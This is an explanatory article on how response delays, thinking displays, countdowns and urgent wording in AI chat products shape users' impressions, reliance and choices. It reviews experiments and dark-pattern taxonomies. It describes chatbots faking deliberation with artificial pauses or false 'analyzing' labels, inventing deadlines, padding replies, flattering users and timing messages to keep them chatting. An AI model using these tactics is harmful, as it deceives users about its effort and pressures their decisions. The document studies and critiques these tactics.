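# Response timing and urgency cues as means of persuasion in conversational AI

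## What timing and urgency cues are

A conversational AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. It can influence people through the content of its answers and through the pace of the exchange. Pace includes how long someone waits for a reply, what the screen shows in the meantime, whether the reply presses for a quick decision, and whether another message arrives just as the person is about to leave. A *timing cue* is any signal a user gets from how long a reply takes, when a message arrives, or what the screen shows during a wait. An *urgency cue* is any wording or interface element that tells a user to act soon, whether or not the deadline is real.

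Progress bars and countdown clocks are much older than chatbots. But pauses in a chat come where a human partner would pause, and Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* that users may therefore read social meaning into them.

### From pressing send to the last word

When a user presses send, the message goes to a data centre, where software routes it to a machine, or queues it if the machines are busy. The model processes the whole message and the earlier conversation, a stage called prefill, and produces the first token. It then writes the rest of the reply one token at a time. Tokens are word fragments, and English text averages about 1.3 tokens per word. *Time to first token* is the interval between sending a message and seeing the first piece of the reply. The *streaming rate* is the speed at which the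 rest appears, in tokens per second.

Time to first token combines several delays. When the research organisation Epoch AI timed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, its figure included the time spent on the upload, the network, routing, queueing, prefill, generating the first token and the return trip. Some of these delays depend on the request. Epoch AI's fitted time for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, was 1.32 seconds for a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.43 seconds for one of about 850,000.

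Other parts of the wait have nothing to do with the request. *Andes* (Liu, Chung et al., 2024) replayed an hour of real chatbot traffic on a server that took requests in order of arrival, and surges in demand pushed the average time to first token to 10.4 seconds. *TokenFlow* (Chen, Yao et al., 2025) found that waits at peak load often passed 20 seconds. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts the usual target for chat at half a second to two seconds. A request stuck behind other work has a long time to first token even if the machine handles it quickly once its turn comes (*A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, 2026). So even a simple question can take a long time to get a response, and such a wait doesn't indicate how much care went into the answer.

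Many current models add a further wait by writing out intermediate reasoning steps before they begin the answer. A product may show, summarise or hide these steps. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore separates time to first token, which for some models ends at the first piece of reasoning, from "time to first answer token", which ends when the answer itself starts. In figures published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 typically finished a whole reply in 4.7 seconds, while o4-mini, reasoning at high effort, took over 40. Waits now depend heavily on the model and its settings. Artificial Analysis gives 2.27 seconds to the first answer token for Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort, and the shortest time in its *Comparison of Models* is 0.20 seconds, for Tiny Aya Global.

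Chat systems sometimes hold finished text back before displaying it. Liu and colleagues built a "token pacer", a buffer on the user's device that stores surplus text and releases it at reading speed, and according to *Eloquent* (2024) Google's Bard chatbot did something similar. App builders can get the effect with AI SDK's *smoothStream*, which collects text into chunks and releases them with an adjustable pause, 10 milliseconds by default. The usual aim is to make reading smoother, but any wait that a designer adds beyond what computation and the network need is an *artificial delay*, and it slows down a person who wants to skim to the end or copy a block of code.

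A worked example shows how the pieces add up. Suppose the first token appears after 9 seconds and the reply has 250 tokens, which arrive at 25 per second:

total time = time to first token + (number of tokens ÷ streaming rate) = 9 + (250 ÷ 25) = 19 seconds

The timings come from the software that Tan and colleagues wrote for their experiment. Their server began fetching a reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o at once, held the text in memory until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, and released it at 25 tokens per second. With those settings, the same 250 tokens would take a total of 12, 19 or 30 seconds. If the first token was ready after 1.5 seconds (an invented figure), 7.5 seconds of the 9-second wait were artificial delay.

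The two halves of the 19 seconds feel quite different to a reader. Liu and colleagues put average reading speed at 4.8 tokens per second, so a reply that finishes streaming in 10 seconds takes about 52 seconds to read. Because the text appears faster than people read it, almost all of the waiting they notice comes before the first token. A designer can lengthen that wait with a single setting.

### The cues and who controls them

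Three parties shape the user's experience. The developer trains the model to write in certain ways. The interface designer decides what the screen shows and when. The *operator* is a business that builds a product on a developer's model and sets its instructions and interface. One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but a shop or bank that puts an assistant on its website usually pays to use another company's model.

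| Cue | What the user meets | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Silence before the reply | Computation, queue and network set the minimum; the designer or operator can add to it |
| Typing indicator | Moving dots or a pulsing cursor | The designer |
| Thinking display | A label, animation or text suggesting that the system is working on the answer | The designer; the model writes any reasoning text on show |
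| Countdown | A clock running towards a deadline | The operator sets the deadline, the designer draws the clock |
| Urgent wording | "Decide today", "only two left" | The model, sometimes on the operator's instructions |
| Message timed to a goodbye | A reply to "I have to go" that gives a reason to stay | The model, through its training or the operator's instructions |
| Unprompted notification | An alert when the user has not written anything | The operator picks the moment; the model may write the text |

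A language model has little control over when its responses appear. It can lengthen a wait by writing more reasoning, but the software around it decides when any text reaches the screen. This division matters for remedies because an operator could still place a countdown beside the chat window even if a developer had trained the model never to invent a deadline.

In the table, *thinking display* means anything from a bare "Thinking…" label to a running summary of the model's reasoning. Lee, Yadav and colleagues (2025) note in *While We Wait* that AI platforms commonly mark processing time with progress bars, placeholder screens and descriptions of the work under way, but that researchers knew little about whether these cues affect users.

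### Why users cannot check them

A user can see that a response took nine seconds, but not whether the answer needed that long. Tan and colleagues note that there is an opportunity for deliberate delays because users cannot readily verify the true processing time. Specialists outside the company do only somewhat better, although they can compare many requests while an ordinary user has a single wait to judge from. Epoch AI sent between 30 and 112 timed requests to each of the four models in its main comparison and still had to use statistical models to estimate how much of the variation came from queueing and routing.

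Displays are no more transparent. *Doherty Threshold*, in the design guide Laws of UX, says that progress bars make waiting tolerable "regardless of their accuracy". That may well be true, and it means a bar can make waiting tolerable without any connection to the work behind it. The same goes for an animation labelled "analysing".

Deadlines and shortages raise a similar problem. Some are real, since a flight has only so many seats. *False urgency* is an urgency cue whose deadline or scarcity is invented or exaggerated, and the clearest examples come from online shops. *Chapter 15* on deceptive.design, a site about manipulative interfaces, describes Hurrify, an add-on for Shopify shops. Hurrify displayed a countdown clock and promised that the sale would end at zero, but its default setting restarted the whole campaign when the clock ran out. The same chapter shows a vacuum cleaner on Samsung's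 website labelled "limited time only", although the offer had run through November and December 2022.

In both cases, a shopper on a single visit saw exactly what an honest seller would have shown. To catch the trick, someone had to check the settings or visit again. A false urgent claim from an assistant is harder to catch, because the conversation is private and there may be no public page for anyone else to revisit.

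Designers and regulators use the term *dark pattern* for a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, against their interests. A false countdown that hurries someone into a purchase they did not want is one example. A hidden cue is not necessarily a dark pattern; for example, most users do not notice a buffer that smooths out text, but it does them little harm.

### The response-time thresholds

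Engineers worried about delays long before chatbots existed, and for most of that time they treated delay as a drawback. The starting point is *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (Miller, 1968). Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, listed seventeen kinds of response and gave most of them their own time limit: a tenth of a second for the feedback from a key press, one second for the next page of a text, two seconds for a routine request. Miller wrote that silences of more than four seconds become embarrassing in talk between people, and that delays of about 15 seconds rule out conversation with a computer. Miller called the numbers "best calculated guesses" and asked for tests in real working conditions.

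The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen later condensed this into three limits, which Nielsen (2023), in *The Need for Speed in AI*, restates:

- 0.1 seconds: the result feels instantaneous, as if the user had caused it directly.
- 1 second: the user notices the delay but keeps an unbroken train of thought.
- 10 seconds: the longest wait before attention drifts to something else.

These limits are approximate. In a 2017 experiment summarised by the Web Performance Calendar, people began to notice a lag in mouse movements at anywhere from 34 to 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65. The nine-second wait in the example above is just within Nielsen's ten-second limit but more than twice as long as the silence Miller thought embarrassing.

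On this view, faster responses were almost always better. Shneiderman reviewed the experiments in *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers* (1984) and concluded that frequent users generally prefer responses in under a second. Nielsen applied the same standard to AI in 2023 and found every system too slow, with average response times from 4.4 seconds for Google's AI search to 41.3 seconds for ChatGPT running GPT-4. By October 2025 he had softened his position, writing on UX Tigers that people who want powerful AI for highly complex tasks will sometimes have to wait.

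The older literature on response time favored speed less uniformly than its summaries suggest. For input errors, Miller recommended that the computer wait two seconds before showing a message, because people find it rude to be interrupted in mid-thought. Miller also observed that a short acknowledgement, such as "I've started doing your work", shows the user that the machine has received, accepted and interpreted the request and begun work. A thinking display serves the same purpose today, provided that it is true. The Laws of UX entry that sets a 400-millisecond target for feedback also says that a purposeful delay can raise the perceived value of a process and create trust, even when the process takes much less time.

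### Four outcomes to keep apart

Claims about the power of timing often confuse different kinds of effect. The *impression of quality* is what a person thinks of an answer, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. One way timing likely affects this impression is through the *effort heuristic*, the habit of judging something better because more effort seems to have gone into it. *Reliance on advice* is what a person does with the answer. *Overreliance* means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, but people can also reject good advice. To measure either error, researchers have to know which advice was correct. Reliance is the main target of *positive friction*, a deliberate slowdown meant to help the user reflect.

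*Choice* covers decisions about whether to buy, subscribe, sign up or keep talking, which often have no correct answer. *Dependence* is use that a person finds hard to reduce, or that displaces their own judgment or relationships. It builds up over time, so researchers cannot observe it in a single laboratory session. A message that keeps someone in a chat for five more minutes has changed a choice, but this does not establish whether a hundred such messages would produce dependence.

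An effect on one outcome is weak evidence for an effect on another. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, longer waits raised ratings of thoughtfulness but did not measurably change ratings of trust or the number of prompts people sent. A comparison can also mislead if the answers differ, since a model that reasons for longer may write a better reply. The cleanest way to avoid this is a *matched-content test*, which keeps the words the same and varies only the timing or the urgency cue.

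## Three views of deliberate pacing

A company that adds a wait or a clock to a chat is setting the pace of someone else's conversation. Some designers think pacing can help the user think. Critics regard hidden pacing as manipulation, because it gives people false evidence or hurries them when they would otherwise have reflected. A sceptic can reply that timing cues have too little effect to deserve this much attention. These positions overlap. Tan and colleagues, who ran the experiment with delayed replies, recommend deliberate pacing, but they also warn that it may deceive and report several outcomes that it left unchanged.

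### Pace as a design tool

Defenders of pacing can start by arguing that no pace is neutral. Tan and colleagues cite older research on *entrainment*, users' tendency to match the computer's tempo. Very short waits rush people and lead to more errors, while moderate waits help them stay in control. If that is right, a designer who removes every possible delay still influences the user, and might as well choose the pace that serves the user best.

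Positive friction builds on this idea. People often accept a fluent answer automatically, and a small obstacle can interrupt the habit and prompt slower, more effortful reasoning. Tan and colleagues summarise a model of positive friction that Zeya Chen and Ruth Schmidt proposed in 2024. The model has four types: friction for self-control, for questioning assumptions, for stimulating action, and for giving efficiency a lower priority. A designer can create any of them with a pause, a prompt or a *forcing function*, a step the user must complete before going on, such as retyping the amount before sending money to a new account.

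On this account, a pause is justified by the use a person can make of it. Tan and colleagues suggest that a learning tool could fill the wait with a question such as "What would you expect the answer to include?", so that students commit to an expectation before they read. They also accept that too much friction becomes a burden, and that even a short artificial wait could be risky in healthcare or finance.

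Friction can be completely open. Benevolent deception goes further, because it defends some designs that mislead. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, define it as "deception aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". (Desney Tan, a co-author, is not the Tan of the delay experiment.) They were arguing against the maxim that good design is honest. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* links that ideal to the designer Dieter Rams, whose principles say that a good product does not manipulate people with promises it cannot keep. Adar and colleagues reply that deception is found throughout interface design, and that researchers had tried to eradicate the malicious kind while ignoring the kind that helps. A progress bar that moves smoothly while the work behind it proceeds in jumps would fit their definition,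 because it makes the wait calmer for the user and helps the company keep a customer.

Tan and colleagues apply a model from criminology to artificial delay, analyzing it in terms of motive, means and opportunity. The motive may be to support reflection or to reduce human error. The means is control over what the system visibly does, and the opportunity is that users cannot check whether the wait is necessary.

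Motive, means and opportunity explain how a deception comes about, but they do not justify it. The countdown clock in the Hurrify shop add-on involved the same kind of means and opportunity, and differed only in motive. Tan and colleagues therefore add two considerations from Adar and colleagues: whether a truthful alternative was available, and how the practice affects users' trust in the long run. Artificial delays will often do badly on the first, because a designer who wants to give students time to think can tell them what the pause is for.

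The most concrete proposal is to tune the delay to the task. Tan and colleagues suggest that writing assistants and research tools might hold replies back, since a very quick reply can look shallow. The software would infer what kind of help the user wanted and adjust its pace, and a short label such as "analyzing your request…" could make the wait feel normal. However, their statistical tests did not show that waiting affected writing tasks and advice tasks differently, so the case for tuning by task is indirect. The label would also be false if the answer had already been generated. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that manipulating response speed "sits uneasily between positive friction and potential deception". They ask designers who use pacing to shape users' interpretations to explain it or let users control it.

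### Hidden timing as manipulation

Critics argue that deliberate delays mislead users. Hard questions usually take longer to answer than easy ones, so a pause is some evidence of thought. If a designer holds back a finished reply for seven seconds, the user sees that evidence even though no further thought took place. The user may then reason sensibly and still reach a false conclusion. A false deadline gives similarly misleading evidence of scarcity, and also takes away time the user might have spent checking the claim or deciding not to buy. For these critics, good intentions don't justify such techniques, because users cannot object to an influence they cannot see.

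Conversation may make the problem worse. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of a dark pattern from screen layouts to the wording of large language models (LLMs), and from influencing choices to influencing beliefs. Unlike a fixed button, a chatbot can adapt its appeal to each user over several turns, in a friendly voice that may lower their guard. The paper's definition includes patterns that nobody planned, such as the flattery that can result when training rewards replies for seeming helpful. Shi and colleagues attribute the manipulation to the choices that shaped the model's output, not to any intent in the model.

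To find their categories, they started from earlier work on deceptive interfaces and language models. They then coded 482 incidents involving chatbots or language models from two public databases, and added a subcategory when several incidents from different sources had the same structure. They ended up with eleven subcategories in five groups:

| Group | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Engagement and behaviour | Interaction padding; excessive flattery; simulated emotional and sexual intimacy |
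| Content and belief | Sycophantic agreement; ideological steering |
| Privacy and data | Unprompted intimacy probing; behavioural profiling via dialogue |
| Decisions and outcomes | Brand favouritism; simulated authority |
| Transparency and accountability | Opaque training data sources; opaque reasoning processes |

Tan and colleagues credit this taxonomy with the idea of "performative deliberation", in which hesitation, slowed pacing or output released in stages simulates mental effort. The phrase is not in the main text of Shi and colleagues' 2026 paper, and no subcategory covers delayed replies, though Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint, which may have differed. The closest passages are a remark that manipulation can work through the "pacing" of a conversation and the entries on interaction padding (wordy replies and needless follow-up questions) and opaque reasoning (invented justifications).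 Performative deliberation is a natural extension of these ideas, but the paper contains no evidence about it.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether people notice the patterns. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, and showed them eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same request. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative, without revealing that one had been written to be. Of the 34, 31 objected to unrequested product recommendations, and the same number objected to a chatbot that turned sexual with a 14-year-old. Only 19 spotted interaction padding, 17 excessive flattery and 15 opaque training data. The padding scenario is the closest to pacing. In it, a programmer asked for a concise explanation of one bug and received a much longer reply. One participant complained that the reply was "just wasting my time", while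 others took the length for thoroughness.

The overall recognition rate is uncertain. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the pattern in 310 of 374 comparisons, or 82.9%, but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the eleven, or 68%. The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer read them a definition, though Shi and colleagues do not say so. Both figures probably overstate how often everyday users would recognise the pattern, because those users do not see a neutral reply alongside the manipulative one.

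Critics of hidden timing can cite the finding that people miss tactics that resemble ordinary helpfulness. A pause before an answer looks at least as ordinary as a compliment. But participants read the replies on slides, without any wait, so the study cannot show whether people would detect an artificial delay.

In May 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation based in Washington, published a broader taxonomy, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026). It lists 37 patterns in five areas: data and memory, misleading information, lost autonomy, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend money. It covers general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika. Joshi and colleagues collected named dark patterns from research on many technologies, removed those irrelevant to chatbots, worked out how each remaining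 pattern could appear in a chat, looked for examples in current products, and grouped the results into themes. The taxonomy therefore mainly describes what could go wrong. The researchers call the effects on users hypothetical and present their own test conversations as illustrations, since a chatbot may answer differently the next time.

Urgency appears in several places on this map. *Pressured selling* includes limited-time offers and repeated nudges to upgrade. *Safety blackmail* means asking for extra personal data when someone is under pressure. In the chatbot example, a user asked for help understanding lab results, and ChatGPT ended its answer by offering to interpret the report if the user shared the details, though it advised leaving out names and ID numbers. *Teasers* hold back something interesting, as when ChatGPT closes a reply with "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". The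 lab example is hard to judge because the offer was also relevant help. It shows how much a judgement of manipulation can depend on when a request arrives, even a reasonable one.

None of the 37 patterns covers response delays or false thinking displays. The closest one, on faked capabilities, concerns chatbots that seem to have empathy or experiences. Together the two taxonomies support the critics' general principle and several claims about urgency, but they contain almost nothing directly about artificial waiting.

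### The case that the concern is overstated

The sceptical position described here combines null results and cautions from several works, rather than reproducing one author's argument.

A sceptic would first separate what people say about an answer from what they do with it. The delays that Tan and colleagues tested raised ratings of thoughtfulness but did not measurably change trust or workload. Many participants who noticed a delay said it hardly mattered. Some tests of countdown clocks have also found no effect on choices. If a cue changes only a questionnaire rating, "manipulation" seems too strong a word for it.

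Novelty also matters. People new to chatbots may read a pause as thinking because they have little else to go on. Tan and colleagues expect that users' interpretations may change with repeated exposure, as people better understand what these systems can do and stop assuming that a quick reply is a shallow one. Their study did not test this, since participants used the assistant for only one session.

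Competition also gives companies a reason not to slow their products down. Tan and colleagues cite research on web search in which people preferred the faster-loading page even when the content was identical. A company that added long waits to make its assistant look thoughtful could lose customers to a quicker rival.

The last part of the case is that chatbots seldom invent deadlines. Shi and colleagues provide some indirect support, since they coded 482 incidents without creating a category for false urgency. Joshi and colleagues illustrate pressured selling with banners and upgrade prompts, and give no example of a chatbot making up a time limit. But neither group set out to count such claims, and an incident reaches a public database only if somebody notices and reports it. Invented deadlines may be rare, but showing that would require a direct count.

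The null results have limits too. Tan and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one, which can matter in a product with a very large number of users. Their participants faced no real consequences for a bad answer. An average can also hide effects on a vulnerable group. Tan and colleagues suggest that novices may trust slow answers too much while experts remain sceptical. The sceptic's case is strongest against the claim that timing has a large effect on everyone, but most critics don't need to show that much.

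### Where the views agree and where they part

People who hold any of the three views can accept that a wait caused by real computation needs little defence, but none of the views justifies an invented deadline that pushes someone into an unwanted purchase. Even benevolent deception has to benefit the user, and a sceptic who thinks such deadlines are rare or ineffective has no reason to defend them.

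Critics of dark patterns don't object to slowing people down either. Joshi and colleagues recommend natural breaks in conversation and summaries of time spent. They do object to the design of ChatGPT's break reminder, which appears during long sessions and suggests a pause. Its "keep chatting" option is a large black button, while the way out is small text reading "This was helpful". This design can push people to keep chatting even though the reminder is meant to encourage a break.

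The disagreements concern the four outcomes that timing might affect, and whether telling users about it is enough:

| Question | Pace as a design tool | Hidden timing as manipulation | Concern overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | A suitable pause stops a good answer from seeming shallow | A false pause makes an answer look more careful than it was | Any effect is modest and may fade |
| Reliance | Time to think helps people catch bad advice | Apparent effort makes bad advice more convincing | Higher ratings need not change what people do |
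| Choices | A pause prevents hasty decisions | False urgency causes them | Many people ignore the pressure |
| Dependence | Planned breaks help people stop | Well-timed messages keep people from leaving | A few extra minutes need not become a habit |
| Disclosure | Keeps the user in control | Necessary, but perhaps not sufficient | Makes little difference if the cue is weak |

Defenders and critics could both be right about how the same pause affects reliance. Nine seconds give a person time to form an independent opinion, but also suggest that the machine was working hard. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the person does while waiting. Testing this would require an experiment that measures whether people follow correct and incorrect advice.

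Disclosing the pause separates these two effects. If a pause helps by giving people time to think, it should still help when a label says "We've added a few seconds so you can think about your own answer first". If it helps only by making the answer look like it took more work, the label should remove most of the benefit. A designer who would not show this label is probably relying on the false impression of effort.

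Critics doubt that a label is always enough. Joshi and colleagues argue that dark patterns can influence even people who are fully aware of them, because they draw on habits such as returning a favour or responding to apparent warmth. A countdown may still make someone anxious after they have read that it is only a sales device. Shi and colleagues found that participants who had recognised a manipulative reply still preferred it in 57 of 310 cases. A defender of pacing can call that informed consent, while a critic can answer that awareness did not remove the reply's appeal. The rate varied from 1 in 31 for brand favouritism to 10 in 19 for opaque training data, so what people accept after a warning seems to depend heavily on the tactic. Shi and colleagues did not test a disclosed delay or countdown.

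## Does waiting make an answer seem better?

The evidence that waiting can make an answer seem better is mixed, although designers who want to add pauses to a chat and critics who object to them both assume it. In typed chat, people rated an assistant's answers as slightly more thoughtful when each took nine seconds to start instead of two. But in other experiments people rated an algorithm's forecasts lower when they were slow, and in spoken conversation a few extra seconds made virtual characters seem less competent. The effect probably depends on how long people think the machine should need.

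### Effort as a sign of quality

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes a test of the effort heuristic that Justin Kruger and colleagues published in 2004. Kruger's team showed people two paintings by the same artist and told one group that the first had taken 18 hours and the second 4. For another group, they swapped the figures. Each group gave a higher rating to the painting that had supposedly taken longer.

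In 2011 Ryan Buell and Michael Norton described a similar effect in online services, which they called the *labour illusion*. People can value a service more when they see it working for them, even if the same result takes longer. *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) cites this research as evidence that a delay can help a website by suggesting that effort went into its product recommendations.

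The labour illusion combines a wait with a visible sign of work. A chatbot can use either without the other, but a pause alone gives people much less reason to think effort is going into their answer.

### Two, nine and twenty seconds

Tan and colleagues tested a pause with a pulsing cursor and no label about thinking. Their 240 participants were American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to either creation or advice tasks, and to a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first token of every response. People in the creation groups wrote a slogan, suggested activities for distracted pupils and filled in the missing middle of an article. Those in the advice groups helped a coworker who could not focus at home, looked for gaps in a memo comparing a promotion with a new job, and improved a reply to a friend who wanted to become a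 full-time artist.

After the third task, participants rated the assistant's answers on seven qualities, from 1 to 7. The wait affected two of them. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 after two-second waits, 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after twenty. Usefulness averaged 6.19 at two seconds and 6.44 at nine, while the twenty-second group did not differ reliably from either. The wait had no detectable effect on clarity, relevance, understanding, trustworthiness or how well the answers met expectations. Workload ratings and the number of prompts were also similar across the waits. The number of prompts depended more on the kind of task, averaging 6.20 for creation and 5.14 for advice.

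The gain in rated thoughtfulness was small, about a third of a standard deviation, and nearly all of it came between two and nine seconds. This suggests that a two-second reply looks hasty more than it suggests that each extra second adds value. The statistical evidence is also modest. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.007. The p-value for thoughtfulness was 0.007, which is borderline, and the p-value for usefulness was 0.028, which is too high.

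About 27% of participants noticed the delay when it lasted two seconds, 66% when it lasted nine and 82% when it lasted twenty. Of the 140 who noticed, 45% said in their comments that it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others suspected a fault, including one person in a twenty-second group who wrote that the response time "made me question if my internet cut off". Only five people, all in the nine-second groups, described using the time to plan or reread, so extra reflection by users probably does not explain much of the difference in ratings.

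Another explanation, that some of the extra thoughtfulness was real, is harder to rule out. Everyone used the same model, but participants wrote their own prompts and had their own conversations, so the answers differed. Random assignment should even out chance differences between the groups, but not differences that the wait itself caused. Twelve participants, seven of them in the twenty-second groups, said the delays had changed how they prompted. One described putting as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid having to send another, and fuller prompts may get better answers.

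The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait exceeded its target by more than 20%. A half-second network lag would exceed that limit for a two-second target but not for a twenty-second one, so the exclusions may have affected the groups differently. Neither problem makes the finding wrong, but the study was not strictly a matched-content test.

### Slow forecasts from algorithms

Efendić and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Across seven studies with 1,928 participants, people generally trusted slow predictions less than fast ones when they came from an algorithm, but more when they came from another person.

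In the first two studies, participants imagined that they were forecasting students' success at a university or sales at a consumer goods company. They received predictions from a colleague or a statistical program called StatCast, with descriptions of the response time such as "immediately" or "after a long pause". A third study, with 486 people, used the sales task again. Participants rated the colleague's slow predictions 4.85 out of 7 for accuracy and the quick ones 3.34. They rated StatCast's quick predictions only slightly higher than its slow ones, at 4.91 and 4.69.

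The seventh study used times close to those in the chat experiment. Participants saw predictions for English football matches that StatCast had supposedly produced in about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13. On average, they rated the quality of the quick predictions 4.84 and the slow ones 4.05, and they favoured quick predictions when choosing which ones could earn them a small bonus. The gap in quality ratings is more than twice the gap in thoughtfulness that Tan and colleagues found, and it is in the opposite direction.

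The penalty for slow answers grew with repetition. In the fifth study, one group saw twelve fast football predictions and another saw twelve slow ones. The slow group's ratings were 0.44 points lower than the fast group's on the first prediction and 0.78 points lower on the last. The gap should have shrunk if people only needed time to get used to a slow machine.

Efendić and colleagues explain the contrast between people and algorithms through effort and expected difficulty. Participants believed slow predictions took more effort, whether they came from a colleague or from StatCast. But 81% thought predicting sales was difficult for a person, while 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. Effort suggests care when a task is hard, but it gives no reason for confidence when the task should have been easy. In the statistical analysis, perceived effort accounted for the higher ratings of slow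 colleagues but had no relationship with StatCast's perceived accuracy.

That explains why effort did not help StatCast, but not why slowness hurt it. Efendić and colleagues speculate that people may take a program's slowness as a sign of bugs.

Two smaller studies of 100 people each then varied difficulty directly. Participants read that the forecaster had nine or ten useful pieces of information, which made the prediction easy, or only one or two, which made it very difficult. People judged slower predictions to be more accurate when the task was difficult. When it was easy, they judged slower predictions to be less accurate in one study, and speed made no reliable difference in the other. These results support the explanation, but difficulty doesn't fully account for the effect, because slowness still helped human forecasters more than algorithms. Also, "difficult" here meant having little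 information, which is different from needing to think hard.

### Can expected difficulty explain both results?

Waiting could make an answer seem better when the task seems hard for a machine. Many people see a sales forecast as a calculation, so a computer that takes twelve seconds to produce one looks faulty. Advice on whether a friend should quit a job to paint may seem much harder for a machine, so an answer after two seconds may look careless. On this account, people compare the wait with the time they think the task should take, and a reply can seem worse for being either too slow or too fast.

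Tan and colleagues did not ask participants how difficult they thought the tasks were for an AI, so their data cannot confirm this. They found no reliable difference between creation and advice tasks, but that does not refute it, since the two may have seemed about equally hard.

The two sets of results also conflict less than they first appear to, because the researchers measured different things. Efendić and colleagues asked mainly about accuracy. The closest rating in the chat experiment is trustworthiness, which showed no reliable change, and an answer can seem more thoughtful without seeming more likely to be right. In addition, people in the forecasting studies read about a delay instead of waiting through one. They took part before ChatGPT existed, when "algorithm" probably suggested a formula more than something that could discuss a career change.

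In a supplementary study, Efendić and colleagues described some forecasters as having average expertise, and participants then judged slow predictions more accurate, whether they came from people or algorithms. This doesn't fit neatly with the other results. Expected difficulty is probably part of the explanation, but people's beliefs about the particular machine seem to matter too.

### Differences between users

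Expectations also come from experience. Gnewuch and colleagues mention that Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot, Mildred, after customers complained about its instant replies. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether such delays help, and the researchers suspected that the effect depended on whether people had used a chatbot before.

In a laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe, 202 people from a student pool each asked a chatbot about cheaper mobile phone plans. The chatbot replied either in less than half a second or after an average of 2.3 seconds. All versions used the same scripted dialogues, so the content was more closely matched than in the experiment with free conversation. The main outcome was *social presence*, the feeling of warm, human contact during an exchange. Delay raised it among people who had never used a chatbot and lowered it among those who had, and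 the two effects cancelled out across the whole group.

Wang and Lo (2025), in *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, compared age groups instead. For five days, 160 people in Taiwan used the messaging app LINE to chat with four characters running on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Some got near-instant replies, while others waited a random 10 to 60 seconds. The table gives both studies' average scores out of 7.

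| Users | Outcome | Fast replies | Delayed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to chatbots (Gnewuch and colleagues) | Social presence | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used chatbots (Gnewuch and colleagues) | Social presence | 4.25 | 3.74 |
| Aged 18–23 (Wang and Lo) | Satisfaction | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Aged 56–81 (Wang and Lo) | Satisfaction | 3.89 | 4.20 |

Wang and Lo conclude that older adults prefer delayed replies and younger adults prefer instant ones. Their evidence is stronger for younger adults. In that group, delayed replies were associated with lower satisfaction, less social presence and much less intention to use the chatbot again (3.43, compared with 4.33 for instant replies). Older adults were slightly more satisfied with the delayed version but slightly less inclined to keep using it, which looks more like indifference than a preference for delay. Wang and Lo suggest that older people process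 information more slowly and care more about emotionally satisfying conversation, but their questionnaire measured neither. Older participants may also have had less practice with chatbots, so the difference between age groups could be due to experience.

The findings about experience may already be out of date. The Karlsruhe study counted anyone who had used a chatbot before as experienced, at a time when most chatbots answered at once. Gnewuch and colleagues expected these users to find a delay odd. But someone who now uses a reasoning model every day has learned that hard questions can take a minute. What counts as a delay has changed too. The delay in the Karlsruhe study was 2.3 seconds, about the same as the shortest wait in the 2026 chat experiment, where people rated answers least thoughtful after the shortest wait.

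### Customer service and speech

Kim, Shams and Kim (2025), in *From Seconds to Sentiments*, showed people videos of a customer chatting with a hotel's chatbot, which replied instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20. In the first study, with 214 participants, the customer was booking a room. When the screen showed nothing during the wait, satisfaction was 5.67 out of 7 for instant replies, 5.62 after five seconds and 4.40 after twenty. A typing indicator (moving dots) raised the twenty-second score to 5.45, close to the score for an instant reply, but made no significant difference to the shorter waits. Neither waiting nor the dots made the service seem better than an instant reply.

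In the second study, 164 people watched an angry customer complain to a chatbot about unexpected charges. The chatbot solved the problem in every version, but only sometimes expressed sympathy. Without sympathy, people's willingness to use such a chatbot fell from 4.43 for instant replies to 3.25 for twenty-second waits. With sympathy, it was 4.44 for instant replies, 5.80 for five-second waits and 5.13 for twenty-second waits. Kim and colleagues think instant sympathy seems insincere, while a short pause makes it look considered. They recommend adding moderate delays to this kind of exchange.

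This is the clearest case here of a short pause making the same script more appealing. However, it rests on a single question, and the participants were watching someone else's complaint. A viewer with nothing at stake may be more patient than a customer who has just been overcharged. The viewer may also get bored, since the booking video ran for three minutes with the twenty-second delay and 52 seconds with instant replies.

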